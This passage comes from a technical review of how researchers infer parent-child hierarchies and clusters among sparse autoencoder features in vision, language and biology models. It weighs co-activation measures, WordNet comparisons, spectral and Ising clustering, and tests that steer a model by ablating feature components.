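where $f_j(x_k)$ is the strength of the child on patch $k$. This is activation coverage, except that patches count for more where the child fires strongly. Suppose a child fires on four patches with strengths of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the parent fires on the first two. Plain coverage is 0.5, but the weighted version is 10/12, or 0.83. The weighting makes faint firings of the child less important. It doesn't help with faint firings of the parent, which the formula treats as simply on or off.

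Feature $i$ becomes a parent of $j$ if $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose this threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. They found that it also worked well on other SAEs and datasets. Still, the choice depends on their judgement of which children are spurious.

The method has no separate rule for direction, because $C_{ij}$ and $C_{ji}$ usually differ. How often a feature fires still affects which children it can have. Ignoring the weights, a feature must fire at least 75 times to cover three quarters of a child's 100 firings. A very dense feature therefore becomes a parent of nearly every other feature, and two features that almost always fire together become parents of each other. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that their graphs typically have no such loops.

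In one example, "military vehicle" has two parents, "motor car" and "military service". Other links connect parts to wholes, such as "alloy wheels" to "motor car" and "rim" to "alloy wheels". "Solar panel" and "charging" are children of "electricity", although the images that activate them look nothing like the ones that activate "electricity" most strongly. The graph doesn't distinguish between these relations, so a link can mean "is a kind of", "is part of" or just "has to do with".

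Knowing a feature's parents also helps in naming it. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a feature by finding the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to its decoder direction. For a feature that responds to baked potatoes, this gave "Inspiron", a line of laptops. When they added the directions of the feature's parents, such as "potatoes", the name made sense. This suggests that at least some links reflect how the SAE builds its reconstruction, with the child adding detail to the parent. However, this structure is partly an effect of training. They used a Matryoshka SAE, in which a small first group of features must reconstruct the input on its own and later groups fill in what is missing.

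To test the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to view the top images for two features and rate how related they were on a five-point scale. The workers rated 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones, and chose "mostly" or "fully" related for most of the linked pairs. But the researchers had excluded everyone who gave any random pair a score above 3. This removed careless raters, but also people who readily see connections, and it guaranteed that no remaining score for a random pair was above 3.

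The raters judged only whether the features were related, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to identify the parent in another 1,000 linked pairs. The model judged both features coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear direction in 376 of those, just over half. Its choice of parent matched the graph in 300 of the 376 pairs (80%), or 30% of all 1,000 pairs.

Grandien and colleagues later used the same formula with a stricter threshold of 0.9 and cleaned up the resulting graphs. They ignored features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images. They dropped roots with fewer than five descendants, and also any feature whose children make up at least 5% of the SAE, since such features are often active on every input and have no particular meaning. They then applied a transitive reduction, which deletes a direct link if a longer path connects the two features. For example, if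 "animal" points to "dog" and "dog" points to "corgi", the reduction removes the direct link from "animal" to "corgi". This made the graph easier to read and hardly changed its scores.

The method produced no graph on CLIP for one SAE design, MP-SAE, which picks its features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Grandien and colleagues think this keeps similar features from firing together. If so, the empty graph is a result of the training and is weak evidence about whether the concepts are related.

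### Masked cosine similarity

Bricken and colleagues had earlier introduced a measure that uses the firing strengths of both features. They needed it to trace how features split between SAEs of different sizes. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two features' activations only on tokens where the first feature fires, then only on tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. If $S_j$ is the set of tokens where $j$ fires, the second of these is

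$$m(i \mid j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_j} f_i(x_k)\, f_j(x_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in S_j} f_i(x_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k \in S_j} f_j(x_k)^2}}$$

The mask restricts the cosine similarity to $S_j$, so a general feature isn't penalised for firing on many other tokens. If "animal" and "dog" in the earlier example always fired with a strength of 1, their ordinary cosine similarity would be 0.32, but on the dog tokens alone it would be 1.

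For features that are either on or off, the masked cosine similarity $m(i \mid j)$ is the square root of the activation coverage, so a similarity threshold requires less coverage than its value suggests. Bricken and colleagues linked features with a similarity above about 0.4, which they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of its richness. For on-off features, this threshold corresponds to a coverage of 0.16, and the 0.75 coverage that Wittenmayer and colleagues require corresponds to a similarity of 0.87.

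Taking the larger of two values makes the measure symmetric, which was no problem for Bricken and colleagues because they already knew which SAE was larger. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws trees of features, which require a direction, so it uses only the tokens where the candidate child fires. It also multiplies the result by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's, to try to weaken links to features that barely fire, and sets the threshold for a link at 0.6. But the multiplier can be greater than 1, so if the child's maximum is twice the parent's, a masked cosine similarity of 0.3 is enough for a link.

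Cosine similarity also doesn't subtract averages, so it stays high even when the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. If the parent's strengths on three tokens are 3, 2 and 1 and the child's are 1, 2 and 3, the similarity is still 0.71. When Grandien and colleagues built their graphs with masked cosine similarity instead of conditional probabilities, the links had much lower coverage and the strengths of parents and children were less consistent. They did get a graph for MP-SAE this way, but its children were, if anything, more general than their parents.

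O'Neill and colleagues matched features between their astronomy SAEs by comparing decoder directions rather than firings. Most of the large SAE's features for periodic signals had a sensible match in the smaller ones. But a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, was also the nearest match for features for Lyman break galaxies and for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. These topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBV, LBG and LTB), which O'Neill and colleagues suggest caused the match.

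### Comparing features with WordNet

WordNet's hierarchy doesn't depend on co-activation, and it includes all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of the image model DINOv2 and checked whether single features correspond to WordNet's more general entries.

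For each feature, they take the set $C$ of classes on which it fires and find the lowest common hypernym $h$, the most specific WordNet entry that includes all of them. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$, the feature's ontological coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

A feature that fires on both of ImageNet's whale classes, orcas and grey whales, and nothing else has a coverage of 1. Olson and colleagues also measure how general the entry $h$ is by the average number of steps from the classes up to it.

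At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception fired on seven species of birds, but its coverage was only 0.119 because ImageNet has many more bird species. By layer 36, there were 90 features that fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They included features for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

That is less than 1% of the SAE's features, though a single error can lower a feature's score sharply. For example, if a feature fires on all ten classes under one entry and on one unrelated class, and the lowest common hypernym becomes an entry with 500 classes, coverage falls from 1 to 0.022. A perfect score is easy for small groups, however. A feature for whales needs only two classes, and because whales look alike, it may reflect visual similarity more than taxonomy.

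Olson and colleagues looked at features one at a time and didn't test links between them. Their results show that an SAE can have features for general concepts such as whales, which a parent-child graph needs, but not that the whale feature fires whenever a more specific feature for orcas does. For text, O'Neill and colleagues suggest comparing their astronomy families with the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, a standard list of the field's concepts. This comparison could test whether the features in a family belong together.

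## Grouping features that fire together into clusters

Functional clusters are groups of features that often fire together. Finding them doesn't require deciding which feature in a pair is more general, as building a parent-child graph does. Almost every feature occasionally fires alongside many others, so the clusters depend heavily on how strongly two features must co-activate before we link them.

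### Clusters on single tokens

Clarke and colleagues looked for clusters in SAEs for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 49,152 features, and in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. Their method has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of features fires on the same token.
2. Convert the counts to Jaccard similarities and draw a graph in which these are the strengths of the links.
3. Delete the weakest links. A search finds the cut-off at which the largest connected group has no more than 200 features.
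4. Collect texts that activate a group, and treat the strengths of its features on each token as a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these vectors vary most, which gives a map of the group.

Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to give less weight to pairs in which one feature fires on all of the other's tokens and many more. These nested pairs are the ones a parent-child graph is meant to find. Step 3 puts two features in the same group if any chain of strong links connects them, even if they never fire together.

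*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a similar method on an SAE with 384 features and 106,360 driving scenes. It drops 125 features that fire on fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one that fires on more than half. It then links features whose co-activation correlation is high enough and keeps connected groups of at least three. It repeats the clustering with different cut-offs, which is a useful check because the result depends so much on them.

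Most features in the graphs have no links. Clarke and colleagues describe these features as independent, but that is only roughly true, since a missing link just means that the similarity didn't reach the cut-off. Many pairs fired together much less often than chance predicts, and some fired together more often.

Joint firing became rarer as the SAEs grew, partly because the larger GPT-2 SAEs have about 30 active features per token whatever their width. If these were 30 random features out of 12,288, a given pair would fire together on about six tokens in a million. With 49,152 features, the rate would be sixteen times lower. Pairs that fire together well above chance also became rarer, which is more informative.

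The clusters also shrank, and a smaller share of features belonged to a cluster, although this share levelled off. These comparisons are harder to interpret because 200 features are 26% of the smallest SAE but 0.4% of the largest.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that small SAEs have to combine features because they have so few. A small SAE might represent a red circle with one feature for red and another for circles, while a larger SAE trained on the same language model could have a single feature for red circles. A cluster that disappears in a wider SAE may therefore reflect the size of the SAE more than how the model organises its concepts.

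### Hubs, spokes and ambiguous words

Many of the clusters have one central feature, the hub, linked to several others, the spokes. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, a cluster for days of the week has seven spokes, one for each day. The hub fires on day names without a leading space, which are different tokens from the same names with one. On its own, the hub looks like a second Tuesday feature, and its role only becomes clear when we see which spokes fire with it. Other hubs distinguish British from American spelling, or "German" from "Germans".

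This hub modifies its spokes, much as an ending modifies a word. It isn't their parent, because it doesn't stand for days in general and the spokes regularly fire without it, but a hub with spokes looks just like a parent with children when drawn.

In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a cluster for quantities fires on the word "of". The hub is a feature for "one of", which is active throughout the cluster, and the spokes include features for "some of" and "all of". When both spokes fire, the text tends to name an amount in between. It may be "many of" if the "some of" feature is stronger, or "almost all of" if the "all of" feature is stronger. The features therefore seem to together represent amounts that none of them represents alone.

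This mixing also depends on the SAE. The cluster comes from an SAE with an L0 of about 80. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in a same-layer SAE with an L0 of 22, but with more distinct categories and apparently less mixing.

Another cluster, in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, separates uses of "how". Some of its features fire for degree ("how difficult this issue is"), others for manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and others for questions ("How did you guys meet?"). In unclear cases such as "how I train you", the activation is split between several of them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such splits could measure the model's uncertainty about what a word means. That is plausible, but an activation vector that lies between two features' directions will tend to activate both, whether or not the model is uncertain. They didn't test their suggestion by intervening on the features.

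They also picked these examples by hand. For Gemma-2-2b, they searched clusters of five to seven features for ones that made sense, and found its clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. The examples therefore show that meaningful clusters exist, but not how common they are.

Some clusters lack an obvious member. A cluster in Gemma-2-2b covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". The SAE has a feature for "one", and its direction is closer than any other feature's to that of a probe trained to detect number words, but it rarely fires with the other number features. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause. The cluster for months in GPT-2 Small has no feature for May, although the SAE has one.

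Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a more general reason why features that belong together may not fire together. They study concepts such as dates, colours and temperatures, whose values lie along a curve or surface in the model's activation space. SAE features often cover separate regions of that curve or surface. In an extreme case, each day of the week has its own feature and no two of them ever fire on the same token. Token counts would then show seven mutually exclusive features, even though they form a group.

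To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the association between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, and a strong coupling of either sign counts as a link. In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been looking for, about uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts.

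The Ising model removes indirect associations, where two features fire together only because each fires with a third. Bhalla and colleagues hope this separates features that jointly represent something from features whose concepts merely appear in the same texts. The separation can only be partial, since the model will still couple two features that fire together because of a website's page layout, unless another feature represents that layout. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

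### Lobes at the level of documents

Li and colleagues looked for much larger groups in an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, which had about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 41. Because they counted co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens, features for different words in the same kind of text could end up in the same group.

They turned the counts into affinities and applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of parts while trying to cut as little total link strength as possible. They call the parts lobes, by analogy with the brain. Unlike Clarke and colleagues' method, spectral clustering puts every feature in a group.

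To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model, recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active on each block, and compared the results with the type of document each block came from. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

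The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five affinity measures, so this broad division doesn't depend on the choice of formula. But it does depend on the mix of documents. The text came from the Pile, which includes a lot of code and scientific papers, and a collection of novels and letters would probably give different lobes.

We can also infer little about any two features from their membership in such a large group. Kendiukhov (2026) makes this point in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, about SAEs for Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. In each layer, 6 to 12 co-activation modules contained between 96% and 99.5% of all features, so nearly every feature without a known biological meaning shared a module with features that had one. Kendiukhov warns that this may be almost unavoidable with so few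 modules.

### Does geometry confirm the lobes?

Li and colleagues also asked whether features in the same lobe have similar decoder directions. They didn't use the directions to find the lobes, so a match would seem to confirm them. They ran two tests:

- They clustered the features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how much one grouping reveals about the other (the adjusted mutual information). The match was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the geometric clusters.
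- They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the 20% of features that they had held out. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are real, and the tests do rule out a statistical fluke. But the number of standard deviations doesn't measure how close the match is. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is nearly fair, yet after a million tosses its total will be about 100 standard deviations from the total expected of a fair coin.

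The phi coefficient gave the best match in both tests. This favors it only if geometry is a good guide to function, which is itself in question.

A more serious problem is that co-activation and geometry aren't independent. Whether a feature fires depends on how well the activation lines up with its encoder direction, so two features with similar encoder directions will tend to fire on the same inputs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) notes the same mechanism for single features, which fire more strongly on inputs that are closer to their encoder direction. Suppose we feed an SAE random vectors that vary equally in all directions. Before any threshold is applied, the outputs of encoder rows $w_i$ and $w_j$ then have the correlation

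$$\mathrm{corr}(w_i \cdot x,\; w_j \cdot x) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

which is just the cosine similarity of the two rows. If this is 0.5, the inputs are Gaussian and each feature fires on 1% of them, the two will fire together on about 0.13% of inputs. That is 13 times the rate for independent features and gives a phi of about 0.12, although the inputs contain no concepts at all.

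Li and colleagues compared decoder directions, but these are often related to the encoder directions. In *Tokenized SAEs*, each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same at the start of training. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope features with those of another SAE and found that most pairs with similar decoder directions also had similar encoder directions. We should therefore expect some match between lobes and geometry even if the model has no functional organisation.

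Neither of Li and colleagues' baselines accounts for this. Shuffled labels and random directions destroy every connection between a feature's direction and its firing, including the one the encoder creates. A better baseline would keep the SAE unchanged and feed it random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Researchers could then recompute the lobes and measure how well they match the geometry. The match found with real text would count in favour of functional organisation only if it were closer than the match found with these random vectors.

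Features with similar decoder directions don't necessarily fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even an SAE with perfect reconstruction can have two features with the same decoder direction that never fire together. This happens, for example, if a feature splits into two that keep its direction but divide its inputs between them. They also prove that two features with perpendicular decoder directions can always fire together.

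*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds that in a TopK SAE, a feature's decoder direction can be correct even if the feature almost never fires, because other features usually have larger activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder and decoder directions serve different functions. The match is therefore not guaranteed, but these arguments don't show how much of the match in Gemma-2-2b comes from the encoder.

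The 256-token blocks are a better defence. Similar encoder directions directly explain why two features fire on the same token, but Li and colleagues also count features that fire on different tokens in a block. One could test this defence by excluding same-token cases and checking whether the match remains. If it did, a likely explanation would be that all the activations in a code document share something that many code features detect. That would be a real but fairly simple property of the model. It would mean that code and English occupy different regions of the activation space, but would not show that the features in a lobe work together.

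Features with similar decoder directions had higher phi coefficients in both layer 0 and layer 12, but the effect was weaker in layer 0. The effect may depend on what the model has computed by that layer, and not just on how SAEs work. However, the SAEs for the two layers were trained separately, and the encoder and decoder may be more closely related in one than in the other.

In Kendiukhov's SAEs, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them. This suggests that features can form clear co-activation modules without having much more similar decoder directions. But averages over pairs can hide a pattern that a classifier would find. In an idealised case with two equally large modules in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, the same small difference would let the best linear classifier assign about 87% of features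 correctly. Kendiukhov's result may therefore be compatible with what Li and colleagues found.

Bhalla and colleagues give more direct evidence that co-activation contains information that geometry lacks. They took the three best features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Conditional co-activation probabilities and Ising couplings separated the three groups most clearly, while the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. The test used only nine features, but it suggests that co-activation can reveal groups without using geometry.

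The lobes are probably real groups of features that fire in the same kinds of document. Their match with the geometry adds little evidence for this, since some match would appear anyway.

### Grouping without co-activation

Other methods group features without measuring whether they fire together. The one that takes the least compute compares decoder directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that this comparison needs only the SAE's weights, but doesn't test whether two features are active on the same tokens.

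The post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applies this idea to GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. HDBSCAN is an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. It put about 35% of the features in clusters in the best layer of GPT-2 Small, but less than 10% in each layer of Gemma-2-2b.

Many of the clusters it found make sense. One has 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "Western". Features for "northern" and "southern" respond to different words, so token counts might well miss their connection. Another cluster has features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". A cluster of 11 features seems to be about cooking, although a language model that labelled them one at a time described some as responding to punctuation or numbers. Using clusters to help label features is attractive, but the post doesn't compare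 its group labels with labels for random groups of features.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether such clusters contain redundant directions. It divides the number of features in a cluster by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of the variation among their directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. The redundancy in Mistral-7B looks modest, because even perpendicular directions would give a ratio of roughly 1.3 when the threshold is only 80%.

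Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compare features by the text around their activations. For each feature, they take the 30 most common tokens near its strong activations and build a graph by linking tokens that often appear near each other. They compare the shapes of these graphs and how often the tokens occur together, ignoring which tokens they are. Two features can therefore be similar even if they respond to different words, such as two features for lists in different languages.

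They tested this on 2,048 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates. They divided the features into ten clusters and labelled each feature by the kind of characters in its most common tokens, such as letters or symbols. The purity of a clustering is the share of features whose label is the most common one in their cluster.

| Features compared by | Overall purity | Purity of clusters with mostly alphabetic features |
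|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | no such cluster |
| Counts of common tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Token graphs found a cluster in which only about half the features were alphabetic, though Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe it as mostly alphabetic and stress that decoder directions found no such cluster. The overall score of 0.754 also seems to be just the share of features labelled as symbols, since two variants of the graph method that found no alphabetic cluster got exactly the same score. If so, putting all the features in one group would have done almost as well as the token graphs.

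Plain token counts did best, but they had an advantage because the labels come from the same lists of tokens. The labels also record only the kind of characters, so a feature for "dog" and one for "parliament" count as a perfect match. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether any of the three methods groups features by meaning.

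## Linking features across layers and testing the groups by intervention

Features that fire together may have no effect on the model's answer, even if their decoder directions are similar. Researchers test for an effect by changing the features while the model is running and checking whether the output changes. Deng and colleagues did this with groups of features that span many layers of Gemma 2 2B. By weakening one group and strengthening another, they could make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria.

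### From one prompt to a group of features

One of their prompts names the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ends with "The capital city of China is". Each layer has its own SAE with 16,384 features. The method has five steps:

1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
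3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, and then any feature that has no links left.
4. Treat each remaining connected group as a component.
5. Ablate each component, which means setting its features to zero, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

Usually only two or three components per prompt had a large effect. To interpret them, Deng and colleagues first read automatically generated descriptions of the features, but these often didn't help. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For the country questions, they then picked components by hand, based on how ablating them changed the model's predictions.

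The China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical. The final China component contains the features that appeared for all three questions about China (capital, currency and main language). The capital-city component contains the features that appeared for all ten countries.

### China, Nigeria and their capitals

To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablate the component for what the prompt mentions and amplify another, raising each feature in it by a fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. They do this on a differently worded prompt, a plain question about China's capital with no examples. The first three rows below come from the original prompt and the others from the plain question.

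| Ablated | Amplified | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | Beijing (97%) |
| China | nothing | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (10%) |
| capital city | nothing | the (12%), China (7%), Beijing (6%) |
| China | Nigeria | Abuja (87%) |
| capital city | language | Mandarin (35%), Chinese (28%), English (20%) |
| China, capital city | Nigeria, language | English (75%) |
| China, capital city | Nigeria, currency | Nigeria (43%), Naira (30%) |

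Without the China component, the model still names capitals, but of other countries. Without the capital-city component, it no longer has a clear answer.

An answer counts as a success if its first five tokens contain a correct response, which is fairly lenient. After steering from China's language to Nigeria's capital, the most likely first token was "Lagos", at 73%, but the full answer also named Abuja, the correct city.

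### Results by task

The other two tasks were translating 11 English words into three languages and transforming eight verbs in five ways, such as into the past tense. In each task, the concept is the country, word or verb, and the relation is what the prompt asks about it.

| Steering | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
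| Both at once | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country results were also high in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. They are slightly inflated because some countries share an answer. France, Germany and Spain use the euro, and English is the accepted language for Nigeria, the UK and the US, so in 12 of the 270 concept-steering cases the model could succeed without changing its answer.

Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked when only the relation changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because a component works by promoting particular tokens, such as French words, and no fixed set of tokens represents "synonym". Attention heads may handle such relations instead.

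Some failures were close to the target. Steering from "fish" to "run" in Spanish produced a word for "river", perhaps because other water-related features were still active. Steering towards capitalisation from a past-tense question produced "The Past Tense Of The Word", so the capitalisation component seems to control a style of writing more than an operation on one word.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether ablating components damaged answers to other questions. Ablating country components left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, but reduced it to 93% on translation. Ablating translation components reduced accuracy to 83% on other translations and left it at 100% on countries and verbs. Ablating verb components reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, so these components were much less specific.

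### What thirty tokens can show

"China" appears only once among the prompt's thirty or so tokens, and any two features that fire only on that token are perfectly correlated across the prompt. The China component may therefore be little more than a list of the sparse features that fire only on "China" in this prompt.

The example countries make this list more selective. If a general feature for country names fires equally strongly on one token of each of the four countries, its correlation with a feature that fires only on "China" is about 0.5, well below the cut-off. This keeps the component specific, but the method will also tend to separate a parent feature from its child.

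The density filter removes features that fire in many kinds of text and could join otherwise unrelated components. It can't separate two rare features that happen to fire on the same token. It also removes features the model depends on, since ablating dense features made the output incoherent.

Comparing prompts is a better safeguard. A feature that fires on "China" only after the words "capital city" will be missing from the currency prompt, so the comparison excludes it. But all three country prompts list the same example countries in the same order, so a feature that responds to the last country in a list could pass the comparison across questions. Comparing the China component with Nigeria's would expose it.

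The verb components didn't have this safeguard. Deng and colleagues used the components from each prompt because these steered best, but the verb results were still the weakest.

### What the interventions leave open

Two features can fire together without the model using either of them. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution, so any change in the output must come from it. The steering results therefore show that the components affect the answers, which no correlation could show. This evidence applies to a model with SAEs inserted, because Deng and colleagues replace each layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

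The links inside a component may not be causal. Each layer reads from the residual stream, a running sum to which all the layers add, so a direction written by an early layer can still be present many layers later. A chain of linked features may therefore detect the same piece of information at successive layers.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) builds the links between adjacent layers into training instead of inferring them from correlations. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations persists from layer 14 to layer 17 with little change, while other features split or merge.

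It is also unclear how much the rest of the group adds to its strongest feature. For country facts, Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect. Concept, relation and combined steering then worked in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for full components. The full group works better, but one feature achieves most of its success rate. Some of the gap may arise because amplifying many features at a given strength changes the activation more than amplifying one.

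*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests whether features have effects together that they don't have separately. The study removed different subsets of the 16 strongest features on a prompt and tried to predict how the model's behaviour would change. Adding up a separate effect for each feature predicted the ranking of unseen subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including effects for pairs raised this to 0.996.

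Summing the effects of single features predicted the results of steering much less well. For 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was 0.587 with single effects and 0.779 with pairs. The effect of ablating a group may therefore be close to the sum of its features' individual effects, while the effect of amplifying several features together can be hard to predict from each one alone.

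Deng and colleagues chose components partly for their effects, so the high success rates apply to those components and not to co-activation groups in general. They also tuned the steering strength on the same cases they report, so the rates are best read as what the method can achieve after tuning. For countries, concept steering worked 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10 but only 54% at 0.20.

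### Later tests with controls

Deng and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of the same size. Birardi and Paulo (2025) report this comparison for similar groups in Gemma 2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They use features from cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the model's MLP layers, and start with the features that contribute most to an answer. They then run four or five related prompts and group the features mainly by the tokens where they activate most strongly. For example, a feature that activates most strongly on "is" just before "Austin" goes into a group for saying "Austin".

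The groups are tested by trying to swap one answer for another, such as the capital of one US state for that of another. One control uses random features, with as many in each layer as the group has. The other uses the most influential features regardless of group, up to the same total influence as the group.

| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
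| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The groups also beat both controls on company founders and painters, though they succeeded in only 42% and 19% of cases, respectively. All three methods allowed a search for the best steering strength for each swap, so tuning alone doesn't explain the differences. The results show that choosing features by concept works better than collecting individually powerful ones.

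In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A large change after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a group is meaningful. Redirecting the model to a particular new answer is much stronger evidence, because random features almost never did this. This makes Deng and colleagues' steering results more convincing than their ablation scores, even without a control of their own.

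Birardi and Paulo didn't compare their groups with those from other clustering methods. *ADAG* (2026), for example, groups features by what influences them and what they influence, and notes that it isn't clear in advance what makes a good group. Running the same answer swaps on both kinds of group would show whether co-activation finds better groups.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tests individual links between features in Pythia-160M, a small language model. It examines triples made up of a feature present before an MLP layer, a feature in that layer's output, and a target feature after the layer. A triple becomes a candidate if the first two features together predict the target better than their separate associations with it would suggest. The paper then tests candidates by removing the output feature and checking whether the target changes by at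 least two standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidates, 38,125 (14.5%) passed this test. In Gemma-3-4B, 12,139 of the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates passed (about 40%). Most links suggested by firing statistics therefore had no strong effect, although some may have had weaker ones. Decoder similarity was more reliable but missed far more strong links. In Pythia, 70% of the triples in which the added feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the target passed, but these made up only 6% of strong links.

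Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reports a much closer match. In Geneformer, more than 90% of the features that responded to an ablation in an earlier layer were also features that co-activated with something in that layer. Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But nearly every feature co-activated with something. Each layer has 4,608 features, which gives these base rates:

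| Layers | Responding features that also co-activate | All features that co-activate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Picking features at random would have given almost the same overlap. The two methods also started from different features in the earlier layer, so comparing them did not test whether they found the same links.

There is a mathematical reason to expect only a partial match between co-activation and effect. Suvorikova and colleagues compare what happens to the output when each of two features in the same layer is removed. If the output depends linearly on the activation, through a fixed matrix $J$, the similarity of their effects across all inputs is

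$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their activations and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder directions. Features that never fire together have a similarity of zero by this measure, even if each does the same thing on its own inputs. Features that always fire together in fixed proportion can have identical, unrelated or opposite effects. Co-activation thus sets an upper limit on the similarity without determining it.

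### Nested components for animals

In a side experiment that bears more directly on hierarchies, Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the class, order and family of 26 animals. For a given species, the component from the class question was generally contained in the one from the order question, which was contained in the one from the family question, so more specific questions added features to the same core.

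Clustering the species by how many features their family components shared produced groups that matched the zoological classes very well, with some notable mistakes in orders and families. However, the model couldn't answer these questions reliably, and steering with the components worked poorly. The nesting is therefore a promising pattern in the firing records, but there is little causal evidence that the model uses it to classify animals.

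## How SAE training hides real hierarchies from the counts

All the methods so far look for features that fire together, but a parent feature and its child may never do so, even if their concepts always occur together. Training penalises an SAE for its active features, and switching the parent off wherever the child fires reduces the penalty. Chanin and colleagues first measured this effect and named it hard absorption.

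### The smallest case of absorption

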